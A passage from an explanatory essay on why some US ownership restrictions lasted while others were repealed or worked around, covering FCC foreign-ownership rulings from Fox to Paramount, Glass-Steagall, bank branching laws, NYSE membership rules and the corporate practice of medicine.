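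These countries took less of a risk than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. No airline loses its routes just because its country repeals a national cap, since a treaty partner can object only once foreigners actually take over the airline. An airline with valuable foreign routes can stay in local hands, and one without them can sell. The treaty clause therefore gives airlines a reason to be careful about whom they sell to and less reason to lobby for repeal, but it gives governments little reason to forbid sales to foreigners.

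This applies most strongly to the United States, where domestic flights are a huge business. An exemption for domestic-only airlines would be valuable to investors and put no foreign routes at risk, but the law has none. Virgin America asked only to fly scheduled domestic routes, so no treaty partner could have objected to its owners, but the Department of Transportation still made it replace its chief executive.

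## Foreign-ownership limits on American broadcasters

The airline and broadcasting statutes both set a 25 percent limit for foreigners, but only the broadcasting statute lets a regulator approve more. The FCC hardly ever used this power for broadcasters before 2013. In August and September 2026 it granted petitions from two large companies that had each asked for permission to have up to 100 percent foreign ownership.

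### The two limits

Section 310(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 limits foreign stakes at two levels. Foreigners may hold at most 20 percent of a company that holds a broadcast licence, and the FCC cannot approve more. They may hold at most 25 percent of an American parent that controls the licence holder, unless the FCC allows a larger stake.

Suppose a British investor wants 40 percent of a Texas radio station. If the investor buys shares in the company that holds the licence, the 20 percent limit makes the deal illegal. But if an American holding company owns the licence holder, the investor can ask the FCC for permission to buy 40 percent of the holding company. The 20 percent limit is therefore easy to avoid, and the limit on holding companies, which the FCC can allow investors to exceed, matters much more.

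Read literally, the statute allows a foreign stake above 25 percent unless the FCC finds that refusing it would serve the public interest. In practice, under the FCC's *Commission Policies and Procedures Under Section 310(b)(4) of the Communications Act* (2013), a company must get approval before it passes 25 percent, and the FCC must first find that the larger stake is in the public interest. If nobody can show that a foreign owner would do good or harm, the FCC's practice therefore blocks a stake that the statute's wording would allow.

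The limits go back to the Radio Acts of 1912 and 1927, according to *Witch-Hunt or Whitewash?*, Taylor's article on the Fox case. Lawmakers feared what foreigners could do with American radio in a war. They wanted to protect ship-to-shore and government messages, and to keep foreign propaganda off the air.

### Murdoch and Fox

In 1985 the Australian-born Rupert Murdoch set out to buy six American television stations from Metromedia. He became an American citizen a few months before the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FCC to Let Murdoch Keep Fox TV Stations*. Citizenship made him eligible to own the stations, but the money was to come from his company News Corp, which was still Australian.

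Murdoch responded by separating votes from equity. He took 76 percent of the votes in the stations' parent company and left News Corp with 24 percent, just below the limit, though News Corp supplied more than 99 percent of the capital. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) put Murdoch's own investment at $760,000, with a fixed return of 12 percent, or $91,200 a year. News Corp was entitled to almost everything else.

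The FCC approved the purchase unanimously in 1985. In 1993 the New York branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, complained that Fox had hidden how little of the equity Murdoch held, and the FCC opened an investigation. The rival network NBC joined the challenge a year later, according to RCFP's *FCC modifies controversial gag order in Fox ownership investigation* (1995). FCC staff recommended that News Corp cut its equity stake from 99 percent to less than 25 percent, Usborne reported.

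In May 1995 the commissioners found that Fox had not deceived the FCC, but that equity counted towards the benchmark, which put News Corp far above it. In July they let News Corp keep its whole stake. They reasoned that Fox had understood the law in good faith, that an American controlled the stations, and that Australian investment raised no security concerns. They also noted that selling the excess equity could bring a tax bill of $200 million to $720 million.

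The tax argument favours whoever sets up a structure early. If the FCC had objected in 1985, Murdoch would have had to find other investors or give up the deal. Ten years later, the same objection would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

James Quello, the only commissioner who had also voted in 1985, wanted to waive the benchmark at once. Fox had created a fourth national television network, a long-standing goal of the FCC. Quello (1995), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, asked why the FCC should enforce a rule against a company that was serving the public well. That reasoning would exempt every broadcaster that serves the public well, so the benchmark would add nothing to the FCC's general duty to check that broadcasters do so.

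Quello acknowledged that the FCC had never waived the benchmark for a broadcaster, but he did not expect many similar requests because he thought Fox's circumstances were unique. The final decision rested mainly on fairness to Fox, and Quello (1995), in *Separate Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, complained that it gave too little credit to the fourth network. The narrow reasoning made the decision less useful to other companies, and Fox remained an exception for nearly two decades.

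The exception grew with the company, however, as the July 1995 decision also let Fox buy more stations under the same structure. By 2000 Fox had 24 stations and wanted to buy ten more from Chris-Craft Industries. A News Corp subsidiary would run the new stations day to day, employ most of their staff and take 95 percent of their profits. In 2001 the FCC approved the purchase without a new review of the foreign stake, because the company that Murdoch controlled would still have the final say over programming, staff and budgets. Two commissioners dissented. A commissioner in the majority replied, in the FCC's *Assignment of Broadcast Licenses Held by Subsidiaries of Chris-Craft Industries, Inc* (2001), that the only alternatives were to undo the 1995 decision or to freeze the company as it was in 1995.

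### Telephone carriers under the same section

Section 310(b) also covers *common carriers*, such as mobile telephone companies, which carry anyone's messages for a fee. The same 25 percent benchmark applies to carriers as to broadcasters, and the FCC has the same power to allow more, but the results have been very different.

In 1997, dozens of governments agreed through the World Trade Organization to open their telecommunications markets, but the agreement did not open broadcasting. The FCC then adopted a presumption in favour of investment from member countries in telecommunications carriers. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) counted about 150 FCC rulings by 2011 that let foreigners exceed the benchmark in carriers. Fox was the notable example of a broadcaster allowed to exceed it.

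This comparison is close to an experiment, because one agency applied the same words to two industries. It shows that something other than the statute's text kept foreigners out of broadcasting, since the FCC could have approved 150 broadcast deals under the same clause.

The trade agreement is only part of the explanation. In 1995, two years before the agreement, the FCC decided to consider whether a carrier investor's home country gave American companies similar opportunities, but it declined to do the same for broadcasters. The agreement therefore widened an existing difference between the rules for carriers and those for broadcasters.

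The FCC said it was stricter with broadcasters than with carriers because broadcasters choose what they air, while carriers have no control over what their customers say. This fits the old fear of propaganda, but lawmakers had also wanted to protect ship-to-shore and government messages, which a foreign-owned carrier could intercept or cut off. NAB argued in 2013 that the main threat had become cyberattacks on communications networks, which would mean the FCC was stricter with the less dangerous industry.

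Differences in demand complicate the comparison. The FCC said it had received far fewer applications from broadcasters than from carriers. But TVNewsCheck's *FCC OKs 100% Foreign Ownership Of Stations* reports that people in the industry thought such requests had little chance until the mid-2010s, so broadcasters had little reason to apply. Brokers also told the FCC that Canadian and European banks wanted to invest in American stations and that the limits had held them back. Neither the carriers' 150 approvals nor the small number of broadcast applications therefore shows how many broadcasters would have found foreign investors.

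### From near-refusal to approval

In 2012 the Coalition for Broadcast Investment, whose members included national networks and station owners, asked the FCC to confirm that it would judge larger foreign stakes case by case. The coalition said the FCC had failed to use its discretion for more than 80 years, which was an exaggeration given the Fox decision. One member complained that broadcasters had to compete with Netflix, Apple and Google, which faced no limit on foreign ownership. Civil rights groups supported the request because minority-owned stations had trouble raising money.

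The FCC agreed in November 2013. It said it had always been willing to consider each case and was only removing uncertainty. It rejected the argument that fear of foreign influence was out of date, because local stations still provide news and emergency alerts. Tom Wheeler, the chairman, said the FCC would not "rubber stamp" petitions.

The FCC's 2016 *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio* gave broadcasters the kind of standard filing and review process that carriers already had. The statute had not changed, but it was now worthwhile for companies to apply. Radio World, a trade publication, is the source for the Pandora and Univision approvals in the table below.

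| Decision | Company | Foreign ownership |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Fox | Over 99% of capital and 24% of votes, held by News Corp |
| 2015 | Pandora, an internet radio company buying a station | Up to 49.99% |
| January 2017 | Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster | Up to 49% of equity, including up to 40% for Mexico's Televisa |
| February 2017 | Frontier Media | 100%, held by an Australian couple |
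| August 2026 | Connoisseur Media | Above 25%; the company asked for up to 100% of equity and votes |
| September 2026 | Paramount | Up to 100% of equity |

Frontier was the first broadcaster that the FCC allowed foreigners to own outright, and it was an easy case. Richard and Sharon Burns already owned 20 percent of the group, which had radio stations in Alaska, Texas and Arkansas. They had lived in Juneau and managed the stations since 2006 (Silverman 2017, *FCC Approves First 100% Foreign Owner of US Broadcast Stations*). Nobody opposed the petition, yet the FCC took eight and a half months to grant it. The approval is weak evidence of how the FCC would treat a national network or a foreign government.

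In January 2026 the FCC turned much of its practice from the previous decade into written rules, which took effect on May 11. *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio* (2026) did not raise either limit. It confirmed that foreign investors do not have to live in the United States, and it extended a safe harbour to privately held companies. Under the safe harbour, a company that goes over the benchmark because of ownership changes it could not control or reasonably foresee can apply for approval afterwards and will normally not be punished.

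Under the order, a foreign investor who doesn't control the parent company may also ask for advance approval to own up to 49.99 percent of it, and one who does control it may ask for up to 100 percent. All three commissioners voted for the order, including Anna Gomez, the Democrat who later objected to the Paramount decision.

### The petitions of 2026

Connoisseur Media's subsidiaries hold the licences of more than 175 radio stations. The company applied in November 2025 and amended its petition in April 2026. Its foreign investors were two Cayman Islands entities and one British citizen. The head of the FCC's audio division approved the petition on August 7 in a *Declaratory Ruling* (2026).

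Paramount's petition was larger, and the FCC approved it in less than five months. Each of the three Gulf funds may later raise its stake to as much as 20 percent of the equity without asking the FCC again, according to *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment* (Manfredi, 2026). If all three did, their combined stake would rise from 38.5 to 60 percent, but they would still have no votes.

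David Brown, the FCC official who signed the ruling, reasoned that more capital for Paramount would strengthen the broadcast industry. He also accepted Paramount's assurance that the investors would have no influence over its stations, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros*. The purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery is on hold because twelve states are challenging it under antitrust law. The trial is set for March 2, 2027, according to Wulfsohn (2026), in *Paramount-Warner Bros Discovery antitrust trial date set*.

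The reasoning about capital is weak. Free Press, a group that campaigns on media policy, pointed out that Paramount's largest shareholder, Larry Ellison, was worth $247 billion. Turner and Wood (2026) argued in *Comments of Free Press* that Paramount did not need foreign money to run its stations and wanted it to buy a company with no broadcast licences. Grantham-Philips noted that if the FCC had refused, the Ellisons and their American partner might have had to pay more themselves. Almost any broadcaster could also say that extra capital would help it compete, so the FCC would have little basis for refusing anyone if it accepted that argument.

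Turner and Wood also warned that the merged company would start with nearly $80 billion of debt. If it needed more money, it would probably turn to the Gulf funds again, and they could ask for something in return. A limit on equity does not address that risk well, because a lender could also ask for something in return. An assurance given before the company is in trouble does not address it well either.

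Their legal argument, that Paramount had to meet the very high standard for exceptions to the FCC's rules, is less convincing. Congress gave the FCC the power to allow larger stakes when it wrote section 310(b), and the wording requires the FCC to justify a refusal. The high standard comes from the FCC's own tradition of treating 25 percent as the normal limit, which the FCC can relax more easily than a statute.

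Numerically, Paramount is a milder case than Fox, but the important difference is who the investors are. In 1995 the FCC relied on the fact that Australian investment raised no security concerns, and Murdoch controlled News Corp as well as the stations. The Gulf funds belong to governments with poor records on press freedom.

On June 16, the Justice Department's committee on foreign participation in telecommunications began a 120-day review of the security risks, according to MLex's *Paramount Global 120-day national security review started by US DOJ committee* (2026). The FCC approved the petition three months later.

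### A limit or a review

The FCC's power to make exceptions may have saved the limit. If the FCC had been forced to make News Corp sell most of its stake in 1995, the company would have had a financial reason, worth up to $720 million, to ask Congress to change the law, which Congress was about to rewrite. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed section 310(b)'s restrictions on foreign officers and directors of parent companies but kept the 20 and 25 percent limits. By then, News Corp, which had the most to gain from higher limits, already had its exception. This sequence is consistent with the exception having protected the rule, but it doesn't prove that Congress would otherwise have raised the limits.

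The airline cap has lasted even though the Department of Transportation can't let foreigners hold more than 25 percent of an airline's votes. This is evidence that a limit can last even if regulators can't approve exceptions.

Since 2013, the FCC's discretion has in effect turned the limit into a review procedure. But the FCC had the same power from 1934 and hardly used it for broadcasters, so discretion alone did not weaken the limit. The limit weakened when broadcasters lobbied for approvals and officials became willing to grant them. The barrier to industrial loan companies (ILCs) weakened in much the same way.

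Opponents also find it harder to stop an approval for one company than a change to a general rule. When the Department of Transportation tried to reinterpret what counts as control of an airline, it had to propose a rule in public, and the House voted to block the rule. In the Paramount case, members of Congress wrote letters, including one from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) objecting that Paramount wanted approval for far more foreign equity than the 49.5 percent it planned. FCC staff then granted the petition without a vote by the commissioners.

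The procedure still affects who can invest. A foreign investor who wants more than 5 percent of a broadcaster's parent, or 10 percent for some institutions, needs the FCC's specific approval. The FCC also sent Paramount's petition to other government agencies for their views on security, law enforcement and foreign policy (*Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling Pursuant to Section 310(b)(4)*, 2026). Paramount's permission for up to 100 percent foreign equity therefore does not let a foreign buyer take a large stake without specific approval. But in these cases the 25 percent figure no longer limits total foreign ownership of a broadcaster.

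Liccardo, the congressman who opposed the Paramount petition, threatened to limit foreign governments' stakes with caps that the FCC could not waive. This would make the rule for governments more like the airline cap. But the caps would cover only companies with FCC licences, and Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, has none. If the three Gulf funds had bought it without Paramount, they would not have needed the FCC's permission under section 310(b).

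## Comparable restrictions that were repealed or emptied of effect

Well-organised groups defended most of the restrictions that survived, but such groups also defended some that fell. Securities firms wanted to keep banks out of underwriting, small local banks wanted to keep large ones out of their towns, and stockbrokers wanted to keep outside owners away from the New York Stock Exchange. All three lost between 1970 and 1999. Doctors still have a ban on companies practising medicine in more than 30 states, but investors direct medical practices in many of those states.

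| Restriction | Main beneficiaries | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of commercial and investment banking | Securities firms | Agency interpretation from 1987, then repeal in 1999 |
| Limits on bank branches and interstate banking | Small local banks | Repeal by states, mostly from the 1970s, then by Congress in 1994 |
| Bar on public ownership of stock exchange members | Established brokerage firms | Repeal by the exchange in 1970 |
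| Ban on the corporate practice of medicine | Independent doctors | Workaround; still law in many states |

### Commercial and investment banking

The Glass-Steagall Act, part of the Banking Act of 1933, separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite securities by buying new shares and bonds from companies and reselling them to investors. *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (Jackson 1996), a report for Congress, lists the act's aims as protecting the banking system, preventing self-dealing and limiting stock market speculation. Without the separation, a bank that had lent $50 million to a failing railway might sell the railway's bonds to its own depositors so that the railway could repay the loan with the proceeds. The act also protected securities firms from competitors that could fund themselves with cheap deposits.

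Section 20 of the act barred banks from having affiliates that were "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing in securities. An affiliate could therefore do some underwriting, but the act did not say how much. In 1987 the Federal Reserve Board first let affiliates of three bank holding companies underwrite securities that banks could not, such as commercial paper (short-term company debt) and mortgage-backed securities.

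The Federal Reserve Board could have read "engaged principally" in the Glass-Steagall Act as referring to a company's largest activity, which would have let underwriting reach about half of an affiliate's business. The Federal Reserve Board (1996) explained that it had chosen a stricter meaning because of the act's purposes and history. It set the limit at 5 percent of the affiliate's revenue.

The limit rose to 10 percent in 1989, when the Federal Reserve also began to let affiliates underwrite corporate bonds and shares. The Federal Reserve Board's *Increase in securities revenue limit for section 20 subsidiaries* (1996) announced a further rise to 25 percent from March 1997, although the wording of section 20 had not changed. The Board said its experience supervising the affiliates, and developments in the securities markets, had convinced it that a company earning a quarter of its revenue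 from underwriting was not principally engaged in it.

These increases were larger than the percentages suggest. Suppose an affiliate earns $900 million a year from business open to any bank, such as trading government bonds. It could earn about $47 million from restricted underwriting under the 5 percent limit, $100 million under the 10 percent limit and $300 million under the 25 percent limit. It could also raise its allowance by taking over more of the bank's government bond trading.

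The limit still restricted banks in the mid-1990s. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* reported that the busiest affiliates were close to the 10 percent limit. They had won a significant share of bond underwriting but little of the more lucrative stock underwriting. Congress had repeatedly failed to repeal the act. In 1991 it stripped a banking bill of provisions that would have loosened the separation, according to a timeline from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. After another failed attempt, the Federal Reserve proposed easing its own restrictions.

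In 1986 the Supreme Court held the Federal Reserve to Congress's specific definition of a bank. Two years later, a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of "engaged principally", a much vaguer phrase in section 20. Vague wording had helped the Federal Reserve enforce the limits on who may control a bank, but here it let the agency loosen a restriction that it no longer wanted to enforce strictly.

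In April 1998, Citicorp, the parent of Citibank, announced a merger with Travelers, which owned an insurance company and the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The 25 percent limit made it much easier to keep Salomon as an affiliate. Insurance was the harder problem, because the Bank Holding Company Act barred a bank's owner from underwriting most kinds of insurance. But the act gave a new bank holding company two years to sell forbidden businesses, and the Federal Reserve could allow up to three more. The merged company, Citigroup, could therefore operate while it lobbied to change the law.

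In November 1999, Congress changed the law that separated banks from securities firms and insurers. If it hadn't, Citigroup would have had to sell insurance businesses it already owned. Already owning them gave Citigroup an advantage similar to the one Fox had gained in broadcasting. The merger that created Citigroup can't explain the whole repeal, since the Federal Reserve had been loosening the separation for eleven years before the merger.

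The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016) describes the 1999 act as a partial repeal. It let banks affiliate with firms that dealt mainly in securities, but kept most limits on underwriting by the banks themselves. The report also notes that several bills introduced in 2015 would have restored the full separation, and argues that the history of Glass-Steagall shows how difficult such separations are to maintain.

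The 1999 act also tightened the separation of banking and commerce by barring commercial firms from buying thrifts. The best explanation for why Congress repealed Glass-Steagall but tightened this limit is who stood to gain. By the late 1990s, banks wanted to sell securities and insurance, and many securities firms and insurers wanted to own banks, so the industry that had once defended Glass-Steagall could now profit from its repeal. But banks had nothing to gain from letting Walmart buy a thrift. The commercial firms with the most to lose already owned thrifts, and Congress let them keep them.

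Research had also weakened the case for Glass-Steagall. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that securities underwritten by commercial banks before 1933 had defaulted less often than similar ones underwritten by investment banks. There was much less evidence about what would happen if large retailers owned banks. Because lobbyists pushed for repeal and the research supported it, we can't tell from the events of 1999 which mattered more. State banking laws allow a better test, because states dropped their limits in different years.

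### Bank branches and state lines

Many limits on where banks could operate began as a way for states to raise money. In the early nineteenth century, states charged fees for bank charters and often taxed banks or owned shares in them. A bank with a local monopoly was worth more, so states restricted branches and kept out banks chartered elsewhere, which paid them no charter fees. Some states allowed no branches at all, a system called *unit banking*.

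These laws hardly changed between the Great Depression and the 1970s. In many states, a holding company could own several banks, but it had to run them separately. A customer of one could not use her account at another, and each bank needed its own capital and back office. This was a poor workaround because the holding company missed most of the savings from combining the banks.

In 1970, 39 states still restricted banks from turning the offices of banks they bought into branches. By the end of 1992, 36 of them had dropped the restriction. Kroszner and Strahan studied the timing of these changes in *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999). They chose this step in deregulation because it had the largest effects on banks' efficiency and on economic growth.

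The study compares two theories. Under the *private-interest theory*, a rule lasts while the groups that profit from it are stronger than those it harms. Under the *public-interest theory*, governments remove a rule when its costs to society become too high. The theories imply different outcomes in states where small banks hold much of the banking assets. The rule should last longer there under the private-interest theory, because small banks have more power to defend it, but end sooner under the public-interest theory, because it does more damage by protecting a larger inefficient sector.

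The study used a *hazard model*, which estimates the chance that a state will deregulate in a given year if it has not already done so. The equation ln(T) = β′x + ε converts the results into waiting times. T is the number of years until a state deregulates, x is a list of the state's characteristics, β measures how much each one matters, and ε covers everything else. The table shows the effect of raising each characteristic by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

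| Characteristic | Effect on the wait | Private-interest prediction | Public-interest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of banking assets | 4.7 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Small banks' capital ratio, compared with large banks' | 2.4 years longer | Longer | Longer |
| Size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years longer | Longer | Shorter |
| Small firms' share of all businesses | About 3 years shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
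| Democrats' control of state government | About 2 years longer | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Small banks held 11 percent of assets on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A state one standard deviation higher, at 16 percent, would wait 4.7 years longer than the average of 15.8 years, an increase of 30 percent.

Insurers had no branches to protect, but they defended the limits on bank branching because they feared that a bank with many branches would sell insurance efficiently and compete with them. The evidence for this is less reliable than the result for small banks, because the insurance effect was no longer statistically significant when Kroszner and Strahan accounted for regional differences.

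The finding about small banks may be flawed because branching limits themselves keep small banks in business. States with the strictest laws might have more small banks because of those laws, and keep the laws for some other reason. Kroszner and Strahan checked this by separating out the states with unit banking, and the result barely changed. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because other restrictions also varied in strength. High loan rates and bank failures had no clear effect on the timing of reform, although the public-interest theory suggests they might speed it up.

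Kroszner and Strahan also studied a 1991 vote in the House of Representatives on allowing banks to have branches in other states. The amendment passed 210 to 208, but the bill it belonged to later failed. Representatives were about 17 percent less likely to vote for the amendment when small banks' share of their state's banking assets was one standard deviation higher. Small banks' capital had no clear effect on this vote.

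The strength of small banks helps explain which states relaxed their branching limits first, but not why so many began to do so in the 1970s. Kroszner and Strahan attribute the timing to new technology. Cash machines and banking by post and telephone made it easier to use a distant bank. Credit scoring let large banks judge borrowers without knowing them, which reduced the value of a local banker's knowledge. These changes made local protection less valuable to small banks and expansion more valuable to large ones.

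| | 1970 | 1980 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | 0 | 18,500 | 122,706 |
| Money market funds | $0 | $76 billion | $745 billion |
| Small banks' share of banking assets | 18% | 17% | 8% |

This explanation is plausible, but their model does not test it, because the technology reached every state at roughly the same time. They acknowledge that a general turn against government regulation could have produced the same pattern. Because the federal government insured the deposits, bank failures might also have mattered nationally, even though they did not explain which states moved first.

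Interstate banking opened up separately. Maine let out-of-state companies buy its banks from 1975, and between 1984 and 1988, 38 states joined regional or national arrangements that let banks from any member state buy banks in the others. These arrangements rewarded states for opening their markets by giving their own banks access to other states, whereas air treaties make it riskier to sell an airline to foreigners.

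The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 mostly extended what states had already done. Small banks had lost much of their protection state by state, so they had less to defend in Congress. The act let states opt out of interstate branching, but only Texas and Montana had done so when Kroszner and Strahan wrote.

### Public ownership of stock exchange firms

In the 1960s the New York Stock Exchange was an association of brokers who wrote their own membership rules, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the exchange had long admitted only individuals and partnerships, on the theory that nobody could hold a corporation to its word. By the late 1960s it also had corporate members, but they could not sell freely transferable shares to the public.

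In the 1969 radio talk *Business review; DLJ goes public*, business professor Ross Wilhelm said the restriction's main purpose was to keep criminals out of the business. The exchange investigated the owners of its member firms, which it could hardly do if anyone could buy their shares.

The bar also protected brokers' income. Members charged fixed commissions, which cost pension funds, mutual funds and insurers a great deal. These institutions could have saved the money by owning brokerage firms, but most were publicly owned and therefore ineligible for membership.

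Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ), a ten-year-old brokerage firm that sold research to large investors, challenged the bar. On May 22, 1969, Dan Lufkin brought a copy of the share offering DLJ had filed with the SEC two hours earlier to his first meeting as a governor of the exchange, according to Puck. DLJ asked the exchange to change its rules and said it would resign if the exchange refused.

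DLJ wanted permanent capital. Bull (1970), in *Signs of Recovery?*, explained that partners could withdraw their money at any time and took it with them when they retired. The SEC required a brokerage firm to have at least $1 of liquid capital for every $20 it owed. Suppose a firm had $10 million of liquid capital and owed $200 million. If a partner retired with $3 million, the firm would have to replace the money or cut its debts by $60 million. When public shareholders sell their shares to someone else, the firm keeps the money it received for them.

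Other brokerage firms soon had the same problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission (1970) reported that many could not replace capital they lost when partners died or withdrew. By April 1970, two thirds of the member firms that carried customers' accounts were losing money on their commission business, according to the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971). In 1969 and 1970, 129 member firms closed, merged or sold themselves to others.

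DLJ's threat was credible because it could trade shares listed on the exchange without being a member. Institutions already bought and sold large blocks directly, in what brokers called the *third market*. Wilhelm put this market at only 3 percent of the volume in listed shares, but expected it to grow quickly if efficient firms such as DLJ joined it. The SEC's chairman mentioned in a speech, *The Regulatory Environment* (Budge, 1969), that another large firm had already resigned its exchange memberships to work in the third market.

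The exchange's governors voted to let members sell shares to the public. Time reported that the vote surprised many people on Wall Street. The change took effect in March 1970, and DLJ went public the next month. American lawyers have no equivalent of the third market. A law firm can't threaten to leave the bar and take its clients elsewhere, because it could no longer practise law.

The exchange dropped its restriction on ownership but kept one on control. A member firm still could not have a parent company whose main business was something other than broking or dealing in securities. A 1972 case shows why the exchange did not judge control by votes alone. Robert Stark ran a small member firm that did almost all its business for Kansas City Securities, a subsidiary of a mutual fund manager. Kansas City Securities paid $1.4 million for non-voting shares that carried 95 percent of the firm's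 dividends. It also lent Stark $500,000 to buy more voting shares.

The exchange voted to expel Stark and his firm, and a federal judge declined to block the expulsion in *Robert W. Stark, Jr., Inc. v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (Brieant, 1972). Kansas City had no votes, but it could close the firm by withholding its orders, calling in the loan or making the firm buy back its shares. The judge called the deal "nothing more than a scheme to get a rebate". If the fund manager's orders produced $1 million of commissions and cost $400,000 to handle, $570,000 would go back to Kansas City.

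*Institutional Membership* (1972), a memo the law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote the next day, said the ruling greatly strengthened the exchange's position. But within six months another memo, *Institutional Membership* (1973), described amendments that dropped the test for parent companies. An insurer's subsidiary could now qualify if half of its own income came from brokerage for the public or trading on the exchange's floor. The SEC ended fixed commissions in 1975, after which institutions had much less reason to own a broker.

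Many firms did not go public until years after they were allowed to. Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, found that investment banks went public in waves, ending with Goldman Sachs in 1999. They argue that partnerships were good at developing employees' skills, and that firms gave them up when technology made those skills less important. If so, the old ban on going public had constrained firms that needed capital, such as DLJ, much more than firms that preferred to remain partnerships.

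### The corporate practice of medicine

Many states bar companies owned by non-doctors from practising medicine or employing doctors to practise it, although they often exempt hospitals. The ban developed in the early twentieth century, when railways and mining companies hired doctors to treat their workers. Its supporters said that doctors should answer to patients, not employers. The ban also protected independent doctors from companies that could bargain down their fees.

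The profession lost some of its power to enforce the ban in 1979, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered the American Medical Association (AMA) to stop using its ethics code against business arrangements between doctors and non-doctors. The courts largely upheld the order. State laws remained, but investors found they could comply with them by using a management services organization (MSO), the structure law firms later borrowed.

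The medical version often depends on a "friendly" doctor. Suppose an investor's MSO manages a practice with 40 doctors, one of whom owns all the shares. She has signed an agreement that lets the MSO make her sell them for $100 to another doctor of its choice. She formally has complete control, but the MSO can replace her if she objects to its plans. A rule that requires only that a doctor own the practice would allow this arrangement.

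In AMA surveys, the share of doctors working in practices wholly owned by doctors fell from 60.1 percent in 2012 to 42.2 percent in 2024. In 2024, 6.5 percent of doctors worked in practices owned by private equity firms, and many more worked in practices owned by hospitals. Exemptions for hospitals have therefore probably reduced doctors' independence more than MSOs have. But the private equity figure may be too low, because doctors might report that a doctor owns their practice when that doctor is a friendly owner, who holds it on paper and cooperates with the investor.

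The evidence on prices is fairly strong. In a 2022 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Singh and colleagues compared 578 dermatology, gastroenterology and eye practices acquired by private equity firms with similar practices that were not. They found that the amount insurers allowed per claim rose 11 percent more at the acquired practices. La Forgia and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* the same year that anaesthesia prices rose 16.5 percent after hospitals and surgery centres contracted with physician management companies. The increase was 26 percent when private equity had invested in the management company and 12.9 percent when it had not.

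Evidence on quality is weaker, and some of the best-known findings concern hospitals. Kannan, Bruch and Song found in *JAMA* in 2023 that falls, infections and other hospital-acquired complications rose by about 25 percent after private equity firms bought hospitals, compared with other hospitals. The finding is a good reason to worry about investors' influence on care, but it doesn't show what happens when an MSO manages a doctor's office.

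In June 2025, Oregon tried to make its ban effective again with a law, SB 951. Support for the law had grown after Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, bought a large practice in Eugene and many of its doctors left. The law bars an MSO and its owners, managers and employees from holding a majority of a medical practice that the MSO manages. It also restricts the share transfer agreements that let MSOs replace friendly doctors, and makes many non-competition agreements with doctors unenforceable.

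SB 951 also forbids an MSO to exercise de facto control over a practice in ways that affect medical care, such as hiring and firing doctors, setting their schedules or deciding how long they spend with patients. This rule is much closer to the airline control test than to the old ban, which was mainly about who owned the practice. Illinois later took a similar approach to law firms. Oregon's law has large exceptions, including for hospitals and companies that provide only telemedicine.

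Existing MSOs have until January 1, 2029 to comply. The delay reduced investors' immediate costs but also gives them more than three years to redesign their contracts or lobby to change the law.

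## Competing explanations of why some restrictions lasted

Two features best distinguish the restrictions that lasted from those that failed. Businesses protected by the lasting restrictions kept profiting from them, and lawmakers or regulators closed the loopholes that investors found. Other common explanations, such as rich lobbies, moral support and the threat of losing a licence, apply almost as well to the restrictions that failed.

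### Industries that profit from the rule

The best-known explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and that it works mainly for their benefit. American oil refiners, for example, sought import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them. Stigler's explanation was that new refiners would have entered the business to share the cash. An industry with political power therefore prefers rules that keep competitors out, such as a ban on certain owners.

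Stigler still had to explain how a small industry wins against a large public. ProMarket (2021), an economics publication from the University of Chicago, traces his answer to Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 10 million customers to 50 firms. Each customer loses $10, too little to justify calling a legislator, while each firm gains $2 million, enough to hire a lobbyist.

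Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways lost business to trucks mainly on short journeys, so he expected states with short rail hauls to set lower limits, and they did. Each additional 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. States with more trucks on farms also set higher limits. Rail haul length, farm trucks and road quality together explained half of the variation in states' limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This suggests that a rule reflects the balance between organised groups, here railways and farmers, and not just the strength of one industry.

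The theory explains how industries get protection better than how long they keep it. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since its creation in 1938, and the licensing of interstate truckers. Congress opened the airline business to newcomers in 1978 and did much the same for trucking in 1980. The airlines lost their protection from new competitors but kept the limit on foreign ownership, so their lobbying power can't explain why only one of these restrictions lasted. Another ProMarket essay, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, puts overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

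Narrow benefits don't always last either. In *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, Haselswerdt (2014) compared all the federal tax breaks and other programmes created between 1974 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end the tax breaks, especially those aimed at a narrow group. Olson's logic suggests the opposite, since a narrow group should defend its tax break well. But a tax break costs the Treasury money that other legislators want to spend, while a ban on certain owners has no line in the budget, so fewer legislators have a reason to target it.

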